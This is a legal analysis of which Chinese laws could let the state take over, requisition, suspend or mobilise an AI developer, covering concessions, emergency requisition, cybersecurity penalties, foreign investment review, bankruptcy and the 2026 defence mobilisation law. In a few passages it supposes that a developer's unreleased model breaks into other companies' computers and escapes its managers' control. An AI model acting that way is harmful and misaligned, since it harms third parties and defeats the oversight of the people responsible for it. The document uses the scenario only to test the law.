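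A court can have a role even when a takeover must happen quickly. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, if a large American financial company does not consent to a government receivership, the Treasury secretary must ask a federal court in Washington for approval. The hearing is secret, and if the judge does not decide within 24 hours, the receivership goes ahead. The judge can refuse only if the secretary's main findings are arbitrary, and a day is too short to check a bank's loan book. But the government has to set out its evidence before it acts, which no Chinese regulator has to do for anyone outside the state.

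## Does any peacetime law let the state take over a non-financial firm?

Outside bankruptcy, no peacetime law in force seems to let a Chinese authority take over the management of an ordinary company. The closest rules apply to companies that supply gas, water or heating under an agreement with a city government. Other laws let officials borrow a company's equipment, suspend its services, close it or reverse its sale to a foreign buyer, but not run it. Most of these measures could apply to an AI developer.

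The table compares each law with a bank takeover on four points: whether management of the whole firm changes hands, what triggers the power, how long it lasts, and who reviews the decision or pays for it. The last two rows come from the December 2025 draft revision of the Banking Supervision Law. The draft is not in force.

| Law or rule | Does management of the whole firm change hands? | Trigger | Duration | Review and payment |
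|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility concession rules (2004) | Only of the concession project | Danger to the public, or a serious breach by the operator | No fixed limit | Hearing if the city cancels the concession; courts; compensation depends largely on the agreement |
| Emergency Response Law (2024 revision) | No; the state uses property | Disaster, accident, public health event or public security incident | Until the use or the emergency response ends | Courts; the government pays fair compensation |
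| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025) | No; fines, suspension or closure | Breach of security or content duties | Until the firm corrects the breach; permanent if it loses its licence | Courts; the firm bears the cost |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | No; suspension of the service | Serious breach, or refusal to correct one | No fixed limit | Courts; the firm bears the cost |
| Foreign investment security review (2021 measures) | No; the state blocks or reverses a deal | Foreign investment that may affect national security | Permanent | Decision is final; the parties bear the cost |
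| Enterprise Bankruptcy Law (in force since 2007) | Yes, usually to an administrator | Insolvency | Until the case or the administrator's role ends | The court supervises; the firm's assets pay |
| Banking draft: financial holding companies | Yes, of the holding company | Actual or possible credit crisis that seriously affects customers | No limit in the draft | No special provision |
| Banking draft: technology suppliers | No; fines and suspended cooperation | Breach of technology or data rules, or false documents | No fixed limit | No special provision |

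### Gas, water and heating

A concession (特许经营) gives a company the exclusive right to run a public service for a set period. China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), issued the current general measures on concessions (基础设施和公用事业特许经营管理办法) with five other agencies in 2024. Under these measures, the government chooses an operator through open competition, and an agreement sets out each side's duties and risks.

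The takeover power is in an older text, the construction ministry's 2004 rules on municipal utilities (市政公用事业特许经营管理办法), which cover services such as water, gas and heating. Article 10 lets the responsible authority temporarily take over a concession project in an emergency that endangers, or may endanger, the public interest or public safety. Article 18 covers misconduct by the operator:

- transferring or leasing the concession without permission;
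- selling or mortgaging the assets without permission;
- causing a major quality or safety accident through bad management;
- stopping business without permission and seriously harming the public.

In these cases the authority must end the agreement and cancel the concession, and it may take over the project. If a gas company stopped supplying 300,000 homes in January because it had not paid for its gas, the city could send in a team from another gas company to keep the network running. The old operator's shareholders would keep their shares, as a bank's shareholders do in a takeover.

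The power covers the concession project rather than the company. The difference hardly matters if the gas network is the company's only business, but if the company also runs hotels, the city has no right to manage them.

The 2004 rules set no maximum term for a takeover, but Article 25 gives the operator a protection that banks lack by requiring the authority to hold a hearing when it cancels a concession and takes over the project. Courts in Shandong province applied this article after the city of Shouguang ended a 30-year gas concession in 2016 because the operator had failed to finish the network. They declared the procedure unlawful because the city could not show it had held a hearing. But they left the decision in place because the delay had harmed the public interest.

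A ministry rule is a weak basis for taking control of private property, because the Legislation Law requires a national law for requisition. Some cities have rules of higher standing, such as the regulation on municipal concessions that Hangzhou's local legislature passed in 2006, which also covers buses, urban rail, sewage and rubbish. But a local regulation still ranks below a national law. A city's best defence is probably the concession agreement, because the operator accepted the conditions in return for an exclusive right.

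That defence would not work against an AI developer, which normally holds no concession and has agreed to no such conditions. A city could perhaps grant a concession to run a public computing centre. It might then be able to take over the centre in an emergency, but not the developers that rent chips there.

### Requisition in an emergency

The Emergency Response Law (中华人民共和国突发事件应对法), which the NPCSC revised in June 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security incidents. It has no separate category for AI. However, Article 59 of the Cybersecurity Law applies the Emergency Response Law to network security incidents that turn into emergencies, so a cyberattack carried out with an AI model could qualify if it did enough damage.

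Article 12 of the Emergency Response Law lets governments at or above the county level, and their departments, requisition equipment, facilities, premises, vehicles and other property. They must return the property promptly after using it or when the emergency response ends, and pay fair and reasonable compensation. Officials who fail to do either can face discipline under Article 95.

A city could therefore requisition a developer's data centre. If it used 2,000 AI chips for 30 days and the market rent was 20 yuan per chip per hour, the rent would come to 28.8 million yuan. The law does not specify whether compensation must also cover the developer's loss of customers during that time.

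It is less clear whether a city could requisition a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. The words "other property" may be broad enough to cover them. Ye Bifeng (2011), in *规则抄袭或细化的法解释学分析*, quotes a Shanghai rule that let the city's information technology commission requisition network equipment and software during a serious failure of public information systems. But the duty to return property makes little sense for weights, because a city could hand them back and keep a copy.

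Ye objected to such rules. Ye read the constitution to mean that only a law in the strict sense can create a power of requisition, so a government department cannot create one in its own rules. Ye also argued that the version of the Emergency Response Law then in force did not let departments carry out requisitions at all. This second argument is now hard to maintain, since both requisition articles in the 2024 text, Articles 12 and 76, mention departments. The first argument still holds, and would also apply to a ministry that wrote rules giving itself the power to requisition AI models.

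Using a company's property is different from managing the company, though the law also gives the government some control over staff and operations. After a disaster, an accident or a public health event, Article 73 lets the government require people with special skills to provide services. It also lets the government stop business activities that could make the harm worse. Article 76 lets the government order makers of essential goods and rescue supplies to keep producing. Officials could therefore use a developer's chips, require some of its engineers to run them and halt a dangerous operation. The developer's board would still control its money, its contracts and the rest of its staff.

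Article 75 is the vaguest provision. When an emergency seriously disrupts the national economy, the State Council, or a department it authorises, may take "necessary" emergency measures, including "control" (控制). The State Council could claim that this includes control of a company, but the argument looks weak because the article's stated aims are to meet people's basic needs and limit the effects of the emergency. Article 10 also requires officials to choose the measure that does the least harm to people's rights. Article 86 requires the government to stop its emergency measures once it has contained the danger, so the state could not rely on Article 75 to run a company for long.

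The NPCSC amended the law again on 6 November 2026. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) names it among the fifteen laws changed that day. The amending decision altered only Article 29, which had required departments at the county level and above to draw up plans for building emergency systems. The duty now applies only to departments at the provincial level and above. The requisition articles did not change.

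The National Defence Mobilisation Law sets separate rules for war and defence. Its revised version took effect on 1 October 2026, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

### Suspending or closing an AI service

Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with AI. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* translates the article, which commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and calls for better ethical norms and stronger risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. Lawmakers added it after some NPCSC members, local authorities and members of the public asked for a response to the rapid development of AI.

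Article 20 gives no agency power over companies and sets no penalty. It could help justify more detailed rules later, but officials could not base a takeover on it.

The law's penalties are in other articles. Under Article 69, for example, a network operator that fails to stop the spread of banned content can be fined up to 10 million yuan in the worst cases. The authorities can also suspend its business, close its website or app, or revoke its business licence. According to *China*, a Library of Congress note on the amendment, the maximum fine for security failures by operators of critical information infrastructure also rose, from 1 million yuan to 10 million. A large AI developer could easily pay 10 million yuan, so suspension is the more serious threat.

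The Chinese term for one of these penalties, suspending a business until it corrects its problems (停业整顿), contains the word used for rectification (整顿) in insurance law. Under insurance law, a team monitors the company while it stays open, but under the Cybersecurity Law the company has to stop work and fix the problem itself.

Even when a company loses its business licence and must dissolve, the state does not take charge of it. Under the Company Law, the company's own directors normally carry out the liquidation. If they fail to act, the authority that revoked the licence can ask a court to appoint a liquidation group. That group would wind the company up, which is of little use to a government that wants to keep an important AI system running safely.

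Article 60 gives the State Council a broader power over networks. The State Council can order or approve temporary limits on communications in a particular area to deal with a major public security incident. Such limits could cut off a data centre, but they would not change who runs it.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法), which took effect in August 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images and other content for the public in China. Officials can inspect a service, and the provider must explain its training data and algorithms if they ask. Under Article 21, the authorities punish breaches according to existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning and order a correction. If the provider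 refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

Suspension under the measures stops the public from using a model, but not the developer. Article 2 excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Suppose a developer finds that a new model, so far available only to its own staff, has been breaking into other companies' computers. Shutting down the developer's public chatbot would not stop the break-ins. The police could investigate them as crimes, and the authorities might impose penalties or order emergency measures. But none of these rules lets a regulator appoint someone to decide which systems to switch off, which to keep running and who may have access to the weights.

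Companies have more protection against these penalties than a bank has against a takeover. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a company facing an order to close or the loss of its licence can ask for a hearing before the decision and sue afterwards.

### Reversing a sale to a foreign buyer

Foreign investment security review lets the state decide who may own a company. The NDRC and the commerce ministry jointly lead it under measures in force since 2021. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou 2026) explains that foreign investors must file before they take control of a company in an important field such as internet services or key technologies. An investor with less than half of the shares can still count as having control if it can strongly influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

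The review has up to three stages, lasting 15, 30 and 60 working days, and the authorities can extend the last one. They can then approve the deal, approve it with conditions or prohibit it. If the parties have already completed a prohibited deal, the authorities can order them to sell the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before it.

Chinese authorities used this power against Meta's roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus, which makes AI agents. Manus had a Chinese founding team but had moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its staff in China. The deal had closed in December 2025, and Meta had already integrated the business, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

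On 27 April 2026, the NDRC announced that the review office had prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to undo the deal (Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026)). The announcement, which Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) describes as a one-line statement, gave no detailed reasons. Zhou thinks that the authorities were worried about losing technology, data and skilled staff, and that they saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid Chinese rules.

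The order applied to a deal between companies based outside China. Chambers notes that the buyer was a Delaware company and that Manus's operator was registered in Singapore. Manus still complied, and by August it had cancelled the sale and was returning to independent operation, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

Chinese officials never ran Manus. The order barred Meta from owning it and left its management to the company. The power also depends on a foreign investment, so if a developer has only Chinese shareholders and no foreign buyer, officials have nothing to review, however dangerous its models may be.

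The parties to a security review have less access to the courts than the owners of a bank under takeover. Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes a lawful review decision final, so the parties cannot sue to challenge it. The measures also provide no compensation, so the companies had to bear the cost of separating their businesses.

### Bankruptcy and provincial working groups

The Enterprise Bankruptcy Law does transfer the management of ordinary companies to an administrator, whom the court appoints when it accepts a case. The administrator takes possession of the company's property, seals and accounts and decides how to manage the company. Article 24 lets a liquidation group of government officials and others serve as administrator, so officials can run an insolvent private company under a court's supervision. In a reorganisation, the court can also let the old managers run the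 company under the administrator's supervision.

This power depends on the company's debts, not on any danger it poses, so it would not cover an AI developer that pays its bills and has enough assets to cover its debts. Even if the developer were insolvent, the government could not open a case over safety concerns alone, since a petition normally comes from the company or one of its creditors.

Provincial governments also sent working groups into two troubled private companies before any court case began. They entered HNA, an airline and property group, in 2020 and Evergrande, a property developer, in 2021. According to both announcements, the company had asked for help. Neither announcement cited a statute, so the working groups' legal basis was the company's consent, not a takeover power.

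### Technology groups with a financial arm

The takeover power comes closest to reaching an AI developer when the developer belongs to a group that also owns banks or insurers. Rules that the PBoC issued in 2020 require a licensed financial holding company when a non-financial company controls at least two kinds of financial firm and their assets are large enough. The group normally sets up a separate company to hold its financial businesses.

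The current Banking Supervision Law does not name financial holding companies, though they may fall under its clause on other financial institutions that the regulator has approved. Article 3 of the December 2025 banking draft would name them, making it much clearer that the takeover article can apply to them. Article 78 would let other laws, regulations and State Council provisions set different rules for them. These article numbers may have changed in the August 2026 draft.

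Suppose a technology group's parent company owns an AI developer and a financial holding company, which owns a bank and an insurer. If the holding company had a credit crisis that seriously affected customers, the draft would let the NFRA take it over. The takeover group could use the holding company's votes at the bank and the insurer. It would gain no votes at the AI developer, because the parent owns the developer's shares.

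If the holding company owned the AI developer, however, the takeover group could vote the developer's shares and perhaps replace its directors, without any finding that the developer itself was in trouble. A holding company is unlikely to own a large developer, because the 2020 rules let it invest outside finance only in businesses related to finance, and in principle limit those investments to 15% of its net assets. A small company that builds credit-scoring models might fit within the limit, but a company that trains large general-purpose models probably would not.

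The parent could still come under financial pressure, because drafts of the banking revision would let the NFRA demand capital from a bank's major shareholders and support from its group companies. A parent that had to find 10 billion yuan for its bank might sell its AI business to raise the money. The parent would choose what to sell, and the new owner would run the business.

For technology suppliers, including AI developers that only sell services to banks, the December draft provides for fines under Article 72 and suspended cooperation under Article 46, but not for takeover. Managers responsible for a breach of the technology or data rules could also be personally fined up to 500,000 yuan. If a supplier gave a bank seriously false or misleading reports, the regulator could order the bank to suspend or end its work with the supplier. This wording is aimed mainly at auditors, lawyers and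 valuers, but it probably also covers a developer that supplied a false assessment of its own model. A bank that ignored the order would be fined and, in serious cases, could lose its licence.

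## What could the 2026 defence mobilisation law do to an AI developer?

Once the state has ordered mobilisation, officials could requisition an AI developer's data centres, demand priority service from its models and put its engineers to work for the army. They would probably still have no clear right to run the company. These powers come from the National Defence Mobilisation Law (国防动员法), which governs how China uses civilian resources for military purposes. The NPCSC passed a revised version on 28 August 2026 after two readings, and it took effect on 1 October.

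The final text, published in 人民日报's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), has 82 articles, two more than the April draft that many commentaries describe. Article numbers in the second half of the law are about two higher than in the draft. For example, the article on which industries owe defence service moved from 58 to 60, so the draft's Article 61, on requisition, is probably now Article 63.

### Who can order mobilisation

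Under Article 13, the NPCSC can order national or partial mobilisation when China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security and development interests come under threat. The president then issues the order. The State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, propose the mobilisation and carry it out.

Article 14 provides a faster route when a direct threat requires an immediate response. The State Council and the Commission may take mobilisation measures themselves and report to the NPCSC at the same time. The article does not require the NPCSC to approve the measures afterwards, and it sets no date on which they lapse. The two bodies could probably requisition property this way, since Article 14 covers any necessary measure in the law. But the requisition power applies only after "the state decides" to mobilise, and it's unclear whether a decision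 by these two bodies counts.

Neither article mentions war or an armed attack. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thinks the revision probably lets China use the law in situations short of war. Global Times' *China strengthens national defense mobilization* (2026), an editorial in a state-run newspaper, rejects the charge that the revision lowers the threshold for war. The change is smaller than the think tank suggests, because the 2010 law also required only a threat and contained the same faster route. The revision added "development interests", but these were already a ground for mobilisation under Article 47 of the National Defence Law, translated in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020).

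The phrase is still vague. A Taiwanese news report, 愛傳媒's *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026), takes it to include overseas interests, economic growth and the security of technology supply chains. On that reading, a foreign ban on chip sales to China could be grounds for mobilisation.

The Party's role has grown. *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, finds that the revision does not radically change the system but in effect removes state bodies from the decision to mobilise. Article 17 gives this some support, because it places the commission that coordinates mobilisation under the Party's Central Committee. The revision also dropped a sentence that had the State Council and the Central Military Commission jointly lead mobilisation work. Legally, though, the NPCSC still makes the decision, except on the faster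 route.

The law sets no maximum term, so mobilisation could last much longer than the two years allowed for taking over a bank. Article 19 requires the authorities to lift the measures once the threat has gone.

### Duties to prepare and supply

Some duties apply in peacetime. Under Article 26, companies must give truthful and complete answers to government surveys of resources that could be useful in a mobilisation. An AI developer might have to report how many chips and engineers it has. Officials have a practical reason to ask. Domino Theory, a news site, cites an estimate by researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology that China's drone industry could meet only 60% of wartime needs. It also cites a Beijing think tank that blames the shortfall on the difficulty of mobilising civilian firms.

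Articles 27 to 29 provide for a catalogue of construction projects and products closely related to defence. If the State Council and the Central Military Commission approved a catalogue that included large data centres, a developer would have to design, build and maintain any such centre to defence standards.

Article 8 is new and commits the state to developing mobilisation forces in "emerging fields". In Tong Xinyu's *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (2026), an interview in the military press, Xu Kui of the National Defence University counts AI among these fields. In the same interview, Li Weihai, a law professor, says mobilisation now extends to data and the allocation of computing power. But Article 8 itself does not require companies to do anything.

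Article 7 requires the state to set up a data system and to collect data "in accordance with law". This wording suggests that officials need another provision before they can compel a company to hand over data. Article 26, by contrast, places a duty directly on the companies surveyed. *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), by Datenna, a company that sells intelligence on Chinese firms, reads Article 7 too broadly, as authority to collect any data closely related to mobilisation from any Chinese entity.

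The duties most likely to affect AI developers are in Articles 47 and 49, which now cover data and software as well as physical supplies. A company that has taken on military research, production or maintenance must stockpile what the work needs, form specialist teams and hold regular drills. After a mobilisation decision, its suppliers must put this work first.

Suppose a drone maker with an army contract uses a developer's model to write navigation software. After mobilisation, the drone maker needs 40% of the developer's computing capacity for three months. The developer must serve it first, even if other customers have to wait. Article 49 provides compensation for direct economic losses to companies that take on the military work, but doesn't clearly extend it to their suppliers. It also doesn't set a price for the developer's service, so the developer might receive only what the drone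 maker pays.

In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Samantha Hoffman, who studies China's mobilisation system, argues from the April versions of these articles that advanced technology in China must permanently serve both civilian and military purposes, because the duty to prepare never stops. Hoffman gives the example of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, and says the legal system treats such a model as a "mobilizable asset" whatever its origins.

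Hoffman is right that the state can prepare to use AI before a war starts, and the final text kept the additions on data and software. Her argument is weaker for a developer with no military work. The stockpiling duty in Article 47 would not apply to such a developer, and Article 48 relies on market mechanisms and encouragement to bring in more companies. In peacetime the developer would mainly have to answer surveys and, if its products were in the catalogue, meet defence standards.

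### Did expropriation replace requisition?

The revised law allows the government both to expropriate and to requisition civilian resources. The final law's tenth chapter is titled "Expropriation, Requisition and Compensation for Civilian Resources" (民用资源征收、征用与补偿), and Xinhua listed both terms when the law passed. *China National Defense Mobilization law*, by the Indian research centre CPPR, paraphrases the main clause as saying that governments at or above the county level may expropriate and requisition civilian resources if reserves cannot meet the need in time. These sources contradict the Institute for the Study of War's report, repeated by Domino Theory, that the government can now "expropriate" private property instead of requisitioning it.

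The 2010 law and the April draft provided only for requisition, so lawmakers added expropriation between April and August. The think tank is right that this lets the state keep what it takes. The power was not entirely new, however, because Article 51 of the National Defence Law already allowed both expropriation and requisition for mobilisation.

Under Article 62 of the April draft, military units state what they need, and the local government requisitions the property, registers it and gives the owner a certificate. The army therefore cannot seize a data centre directly under the draft's requisition chapter. Article 63 exempts homes, household necessities and what care institutions need for the people they look after. Under Article 65, the government must return property after use, restore its original function if the army has altered it, and pay fair and reasonable compensation for direct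 economic losses and for property that is lost or beyond repair.

The final law appears to have kept these rules. *国防动员人人有责* (Xue Ling, 2026) reports that a mobilisation office in Nanjing described the same exemptions, certificates, and duties to return property and compensate owners at a briefing in November.

These rules fit expropriation badly, because the state keeps what it expropriates. The briefing included no method for pricing that property. An owner could argue for full market value, but the phrase "direct economic losses" may let officials offer less.

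Article 61 of the April draft defines the civilian resources the state can take as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials (物资) used for production, services and daily life. Shares in a company do not fit this definition. Yang Tai-yuan, the chairman of a Taiwanese security association quoted by Domino Theory, calls the law a "blank check" because any company operating in China could face expropriation or requisition. His warning is fair for a company's buildings and machines, but the draft's definition doesn't cover the company itself.

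Article 66 of the draft makes an exception to the need for a mobilisation decision. It leaves requisition for military exercises and training to rules made by the State Council and the Central Military Commission. A developer could therefore have to lend equipment for an exercise in peacetime.

### Control over whole industries

After a mobilisation decision, Article 71 of the April draft would allow "special measures" in the area being mobilised. These include control (管制) over industries such as finance, telecommunications, information networks, energy and commerce. Officials could also restrict the movement of people and goods, impose special working arrangements in companies, and take "other special measures". The article's list of measures does not name AI, but an online AI service would probably count as part of information networks.

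Under Article 72 of the draft, the State Council and the Central Military Commission decide on special measures. Provincial governments and military bodies carry out measures that cover only part of a province. Companies in the area must obey the authority in charge. According to Datenna, the final law adds that special measures must be necessary, reasonable and timely. A company could cite this requirement against an excessive order, though the wording leaves officials plenty of discretion.

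### An invented AI developer under mobilisation

Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, two data centres and a large model that it offers to the public, but no military contracts. The NPCSC then orders partial mobilisation in the developer's province, and the army wants to use AI to plan its supply routes.

| What the state wants | Closest provision | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Final law, Chapter 10; April draft, Articles 61 to 65 | Compensation for lost profits, and the price if the state keeps the property |
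| Model weights | Final law, Article 49 | Whether the developer must hand over a copy |
| Staff time | Final law, Articles 35 and 60; April draft, Articles 55 to 60 | Whether the state repays the wages of staff on defence service |
| Management | April draft, Article 71 | Whether "control" of an industry includes appointing a company's managers |

The data centres are the easiest to take, because they are facilities and equipment. If reserves of computing power were insufficient, the city could requisition the data centres for as long as the army needed them. Compensation might not cover the developer's whole loss. Suppose the developer normally earns 9 million yuan a day from the data centres and spends 4 million a day to run them. If the city uses them for 90 days while the developer keeps paying the running costs, the developer loses 810 million yuan of revenue, of which 360 million would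 have covered those costs and 450 million would have been profit. A claim for the 360 million looks strong, but officials could treat the lost profit as an indirect loss and refuse to pay it.

The weights are harder to requisition. They are not obviously "materials", and Articles 47 and 49 name data and software separately from equipment and materials, so lawmakers knew how to include data and software. The city could argue that the weights come with the servers that store them, but possession of a server does not clearly include the right to copy or use its contents. Article 11 also requires everyone involved in mobilisation to keep trade secrets confidential.

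Article 49 offers a better route to the model. If the developer supplied software to a company doing military work, it would have to give that work priority. Perhaps it could do this by running the model on its own computers and returning the answers, without releasing the weights. The army might reject this arrangement for secret work or for equipment that must work offline, and the article does not settle whether the developer could then keep the weights. The developer in this example has no such customer yet, so officials would first have to arrange a contract or assign it a task.

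Staff are more exposed, because Articles 55 and 56 of the April draft let local governments call on men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for defence service, which includes supporting military operations. CPPR reports the same ages for the final law. The draft waives the age limits for specialists with particular skills. Under Article 60 of the draft, employees on defence service keep their normal pay from their employer, so the developer could be paying engineers working for the army. The article does not provide for repaying the developer.

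Some engineers could also receive a military call-up under Article 35. Xu Kui explains that the reserve pool now includes technical specialists who have joined the militia or registered for military service. Article 60 of the final law imposes defence service on companies in listed sectors such as telecommunications, cybersecurity and military research. AI is not on the list, but a developer that also sells cybersecurity services would probably be covered.

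To take over a developer's management, officials would have to rely on their control of the information networks industry, the special working arrangements or the "other special measures". They could plausibly tell the developer which customers to serve first, when to shut down its public service and what hours its staff should work, which would take away much of the board's practical freedom.

The board would still be in place, however. The April draft has no provision for appointing a takeover group, collecting the company's seals or suspending its shareholders' meeting. The State Council wrote all of these into its 2008 regulations on securities firms, so their absence from a law this detailed is evidence against reading them into the word "control". The developer's directors could still sign contracts, borrow money, hire staff and sell parts of the business, as long as they obeyed the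 special measures. The state could not get around the board by expropriating every machine either, because it would then own the machines but not the company's contracts or shares.

Russia has used a management power in wartime. In 2023 it placed the local subsidiaries of Danone and Carlsberg under "temporary management", as Kwiatkowski recalls in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*. The foreign parents kept formal ownership while people chosen by the state ran the businesses. China's lawmakers had this example available when they revised the law, but the April draft included no equivalent power.

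If the developer refused to cooperate, Article 77 of the April draft would let the government set a deadline, then force the developer to comply and fine it. The article sets no maximum fine. The developer could probably sue the city over a requisition or the compensation, because Article 12 of the Administrative Litigation Law expressly covers both. It could not ask a court to review the mobilisation decision itself, which the NPCSC makes. Article 75 of the draft suspends legal time limits if mobilisation disrupts the courts, so the developer could still bring its claim afterwards.

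All of these powers also depend on a defence purpose. Article 2 defines mobilisation as turning economic and social strength into defence strength in response to a threat. A model that broke into other companies' computers might count as a threat to national security, since Article 13 does not require a foreign enemy. But officials would want to contain the model rather than use it for defence, so the case fits the law's purpose badly. A mobilisation order would give them a stronger claim on the developer's machines and staff, but no clear authority to replace the managers who had lost control of the model.

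## Could China create a takeover power for AI developers?

The NPCSC could give a regulator the power to take over an AI developer, and nothing in the constitution forbids it. A ministry could not lawfully create this power on its own, and it is unclear whether the State Council could do so without the NPCSC's authorisation. Writing a workable statute would be harder than finding the authority to pass one, because bank takeovers depend on licences, measurable losses and healthy banks that can take on the business, and the AI industry has few equivalents.

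### Is a takeover a taking of property?

Article 13 of the constitution protects citizens' lawful private property. The state may expropriate or requisition it in the public interest, but only in accordance with law and with compensation. A company is not a citizen, so a developer would rely more directly on the Civil Code. Article 117 requires fair and reasonable compensation whenever the state expropriates or requisitions movable or immovable property in the public interest. Article 245 allows requisition for urgent needs such as disaster relief and epidemic control, and requires the state to return the property after use.

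On a strict reading, a takeover falls outside these rules. Ownership doesn't change, so there is no expropriation. It is not quite a requisition either, because a takeover group runs the company's property for the company's own account, while a city that requisitions a data centre uses it for the city's purposes. Shares are also neither movable nor immovable property in the ordinary sense. Existing law supports this reading, since a bank's owners receive no compensation for a lawful takeover.

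The strict reading is less convincing for a solvent AI developer. A bank's takeover group works for depositors, who have claims on the bank. A group that took over a developer to protect the public would use the company's computers and staff for the state's purposes. If it stopped the paid service for two months and used 5,000 of the developer's chips to test whether a model was dangerous, that would look very much like requisitioning the chips, whatever the statute called it.

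International tribunals have sometimes found that a state took property without a transfer of legal title. In *Starrett Housing v. Iran* (1983), the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal held that Iran had taken an American company's housing project by appointing a temporary manager. Chinese courts don't have to follow that ruling, but foreign investors in a Chinese developer could make the same argument under an investment treaty. They might still lose. China's treaty with Canada, for example, covers measures equivalent to expropriation but, except in rare circumstances, excludes non-discriminatory measures that protect public safety.

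The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 2025, adds some protection for Chinese-owned companies. *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, by NPCSC chairman Zhao Leji (2026), lists equal protection and fair competition among the law's principles. Article 58 protects a private company's property and its autonomy in running its business. Article 61 requires officials to keep strictly to their legal powers and procedures when they expropriate or requisition property, and to pay fair compensation. These articles would help a developer challenge a takeover that had no statutory basis. The NPCSC could still create one, because a new AI law would have the same rank and could make an exception.

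### Why a ministry could not do it alone

Under Article 11 of the Legislation Law, only a law can govern expropriation, requisition or the basic civil system, which arguably includes the rules on who may act for a company. A takeover power could therefore need a law even if a takeover is not a requisition. Whether a takeover counts as a requisition probably matters more for compensation than for whether a law is needed.

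The Administrative Compulsion Law, in force since 2012, leads to a similar result. Its definition of compulsory measures includes temporary control of a company's property to prevent harm or keep a danger from spreading, which fits an AI takeover quite well. Under Article 10, only a law can normally create such a measure, and ministries cannot create any. If no law covers the subject, the State Council can create some measures by regulation, but not those that require a law.

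Financial regulators have more freedom because Article 3 of the same law leaves prudential measures in finance to the financial statutes and regulations. Unless lawmakers wrote a similar exemption for an AI regulator, its takeovers would have to follow the general rules on notice, reasons and the right to object.

The NPCSC could also authorise the State Council to issue regulations before a law exists. Article 12 of the Legislation Law allows this for some reserved subjects. It excludes crimes and punishments, political rights, personal liberty and the court system, but not property. The authorisation must state its purpose, scope, term and principles. It normally lasts no more than five years, and the State Council cannot pass the power on to a ministry.

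Authorisations used to be looser. A 1985 decision delegated taxing power to the State Council, and the legislature revoked it in 2025 in a clean-up of old laws, according to NPC Observer. A newer kind of authorisation lets the State Council temporarily adjust an existing law. For example, it may adjust parts of the Seed Law in a free-trade zone in Xinjiang, according to Zhao's report. This kind would be of little use for taking over AI developers, because there is no existing takeover rule to adjust.

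### An AI law

A comprehensive AI law would be the most natural place for a takeover power, but China doesn't have one. The State Council planned to submit a draft to the NPCSC in 2023, according to Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023). More than three years later, the NPCSC has no such bill under review.

An AI law is in the preparatory tier of the NPCSC's legislative plan for 2026, where departments do research and drafting and the NPCSC reviews a bill only as circumstances allow. It is not among the 15 bills listed for continued review or the 19 listed for a first reading. A revision of the State Compensation Law, which could matter as much to a developer's owners, is also in the preparatory tier. The plan also allows the NPCSC to take up unlisted bills on subjects such as national security and new technology, so a low place in the plan doesn't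 rule out quick action.

Official statements on AI legislation have become more definite during the year. In March the NPCSC promised to strengthen research on AI legislation, CGTN (2026) reported. In May the State Council put faster work on a comprehensive law on its agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). Caixin reported that on 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency (NDRC), promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems and faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law. None of these statements mentions a takeover power.

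Some scholars would wait longer. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily that China should continue with rules for particular fields and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe. Zhi wants lawmakers to put innovation first, but also to move the requirements for algorithm filing and safety assessment from ministry rules into higher-ranking legislation. Dai Xin of Peking University said in the same interview that the law should set out who decides each matter and by what procedure. Those provisions would be a good place to specify who may act when a developer loses control of a model.

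### Takeover in the scholars' drafts

The closest published Chinese proposal is Article 16 of *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a March 2024 draft by seven scholars and engineers. The article covers computing infrastructure, such as data centres. If major risks arise in its operation, or the operator can no longer run it, an AI authority at provincial level or above could appoint another operator to act as trustee or take it over.

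This takeover clause, the last paragraph of the article, resembles the custody and takeover rules for securities firms, but it is a single sentence that sets no time limit and provides no compensation. Its aim is to keep the infrastructure running stably, which suits a data centre whose owner has run out of money but not a model that officials need to switch off. The power also covers only the infrastructure, not the company. If a developer owned its data centre, the new operator would control the machines that run the model, but the developer's board would still control the weights, the staff and the contracts.

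Other articles in the draft come close to a takeover. Article 50 defines "critical AI" to include foundation models above a certain level of computing power, size and use. Under Article 56, developers of critical AI must have an emergency plan and may interrupt operations when necessary, so the developer decides whether to stop. Under Article 57, a developer that merges, splits or dissolves must report this and deal with its critical AI as the authority requires, which could let officials decide where a failed developer's model goes. Article 65 lets officials seize equipment if there is evidence it was used for illegal AI activities.

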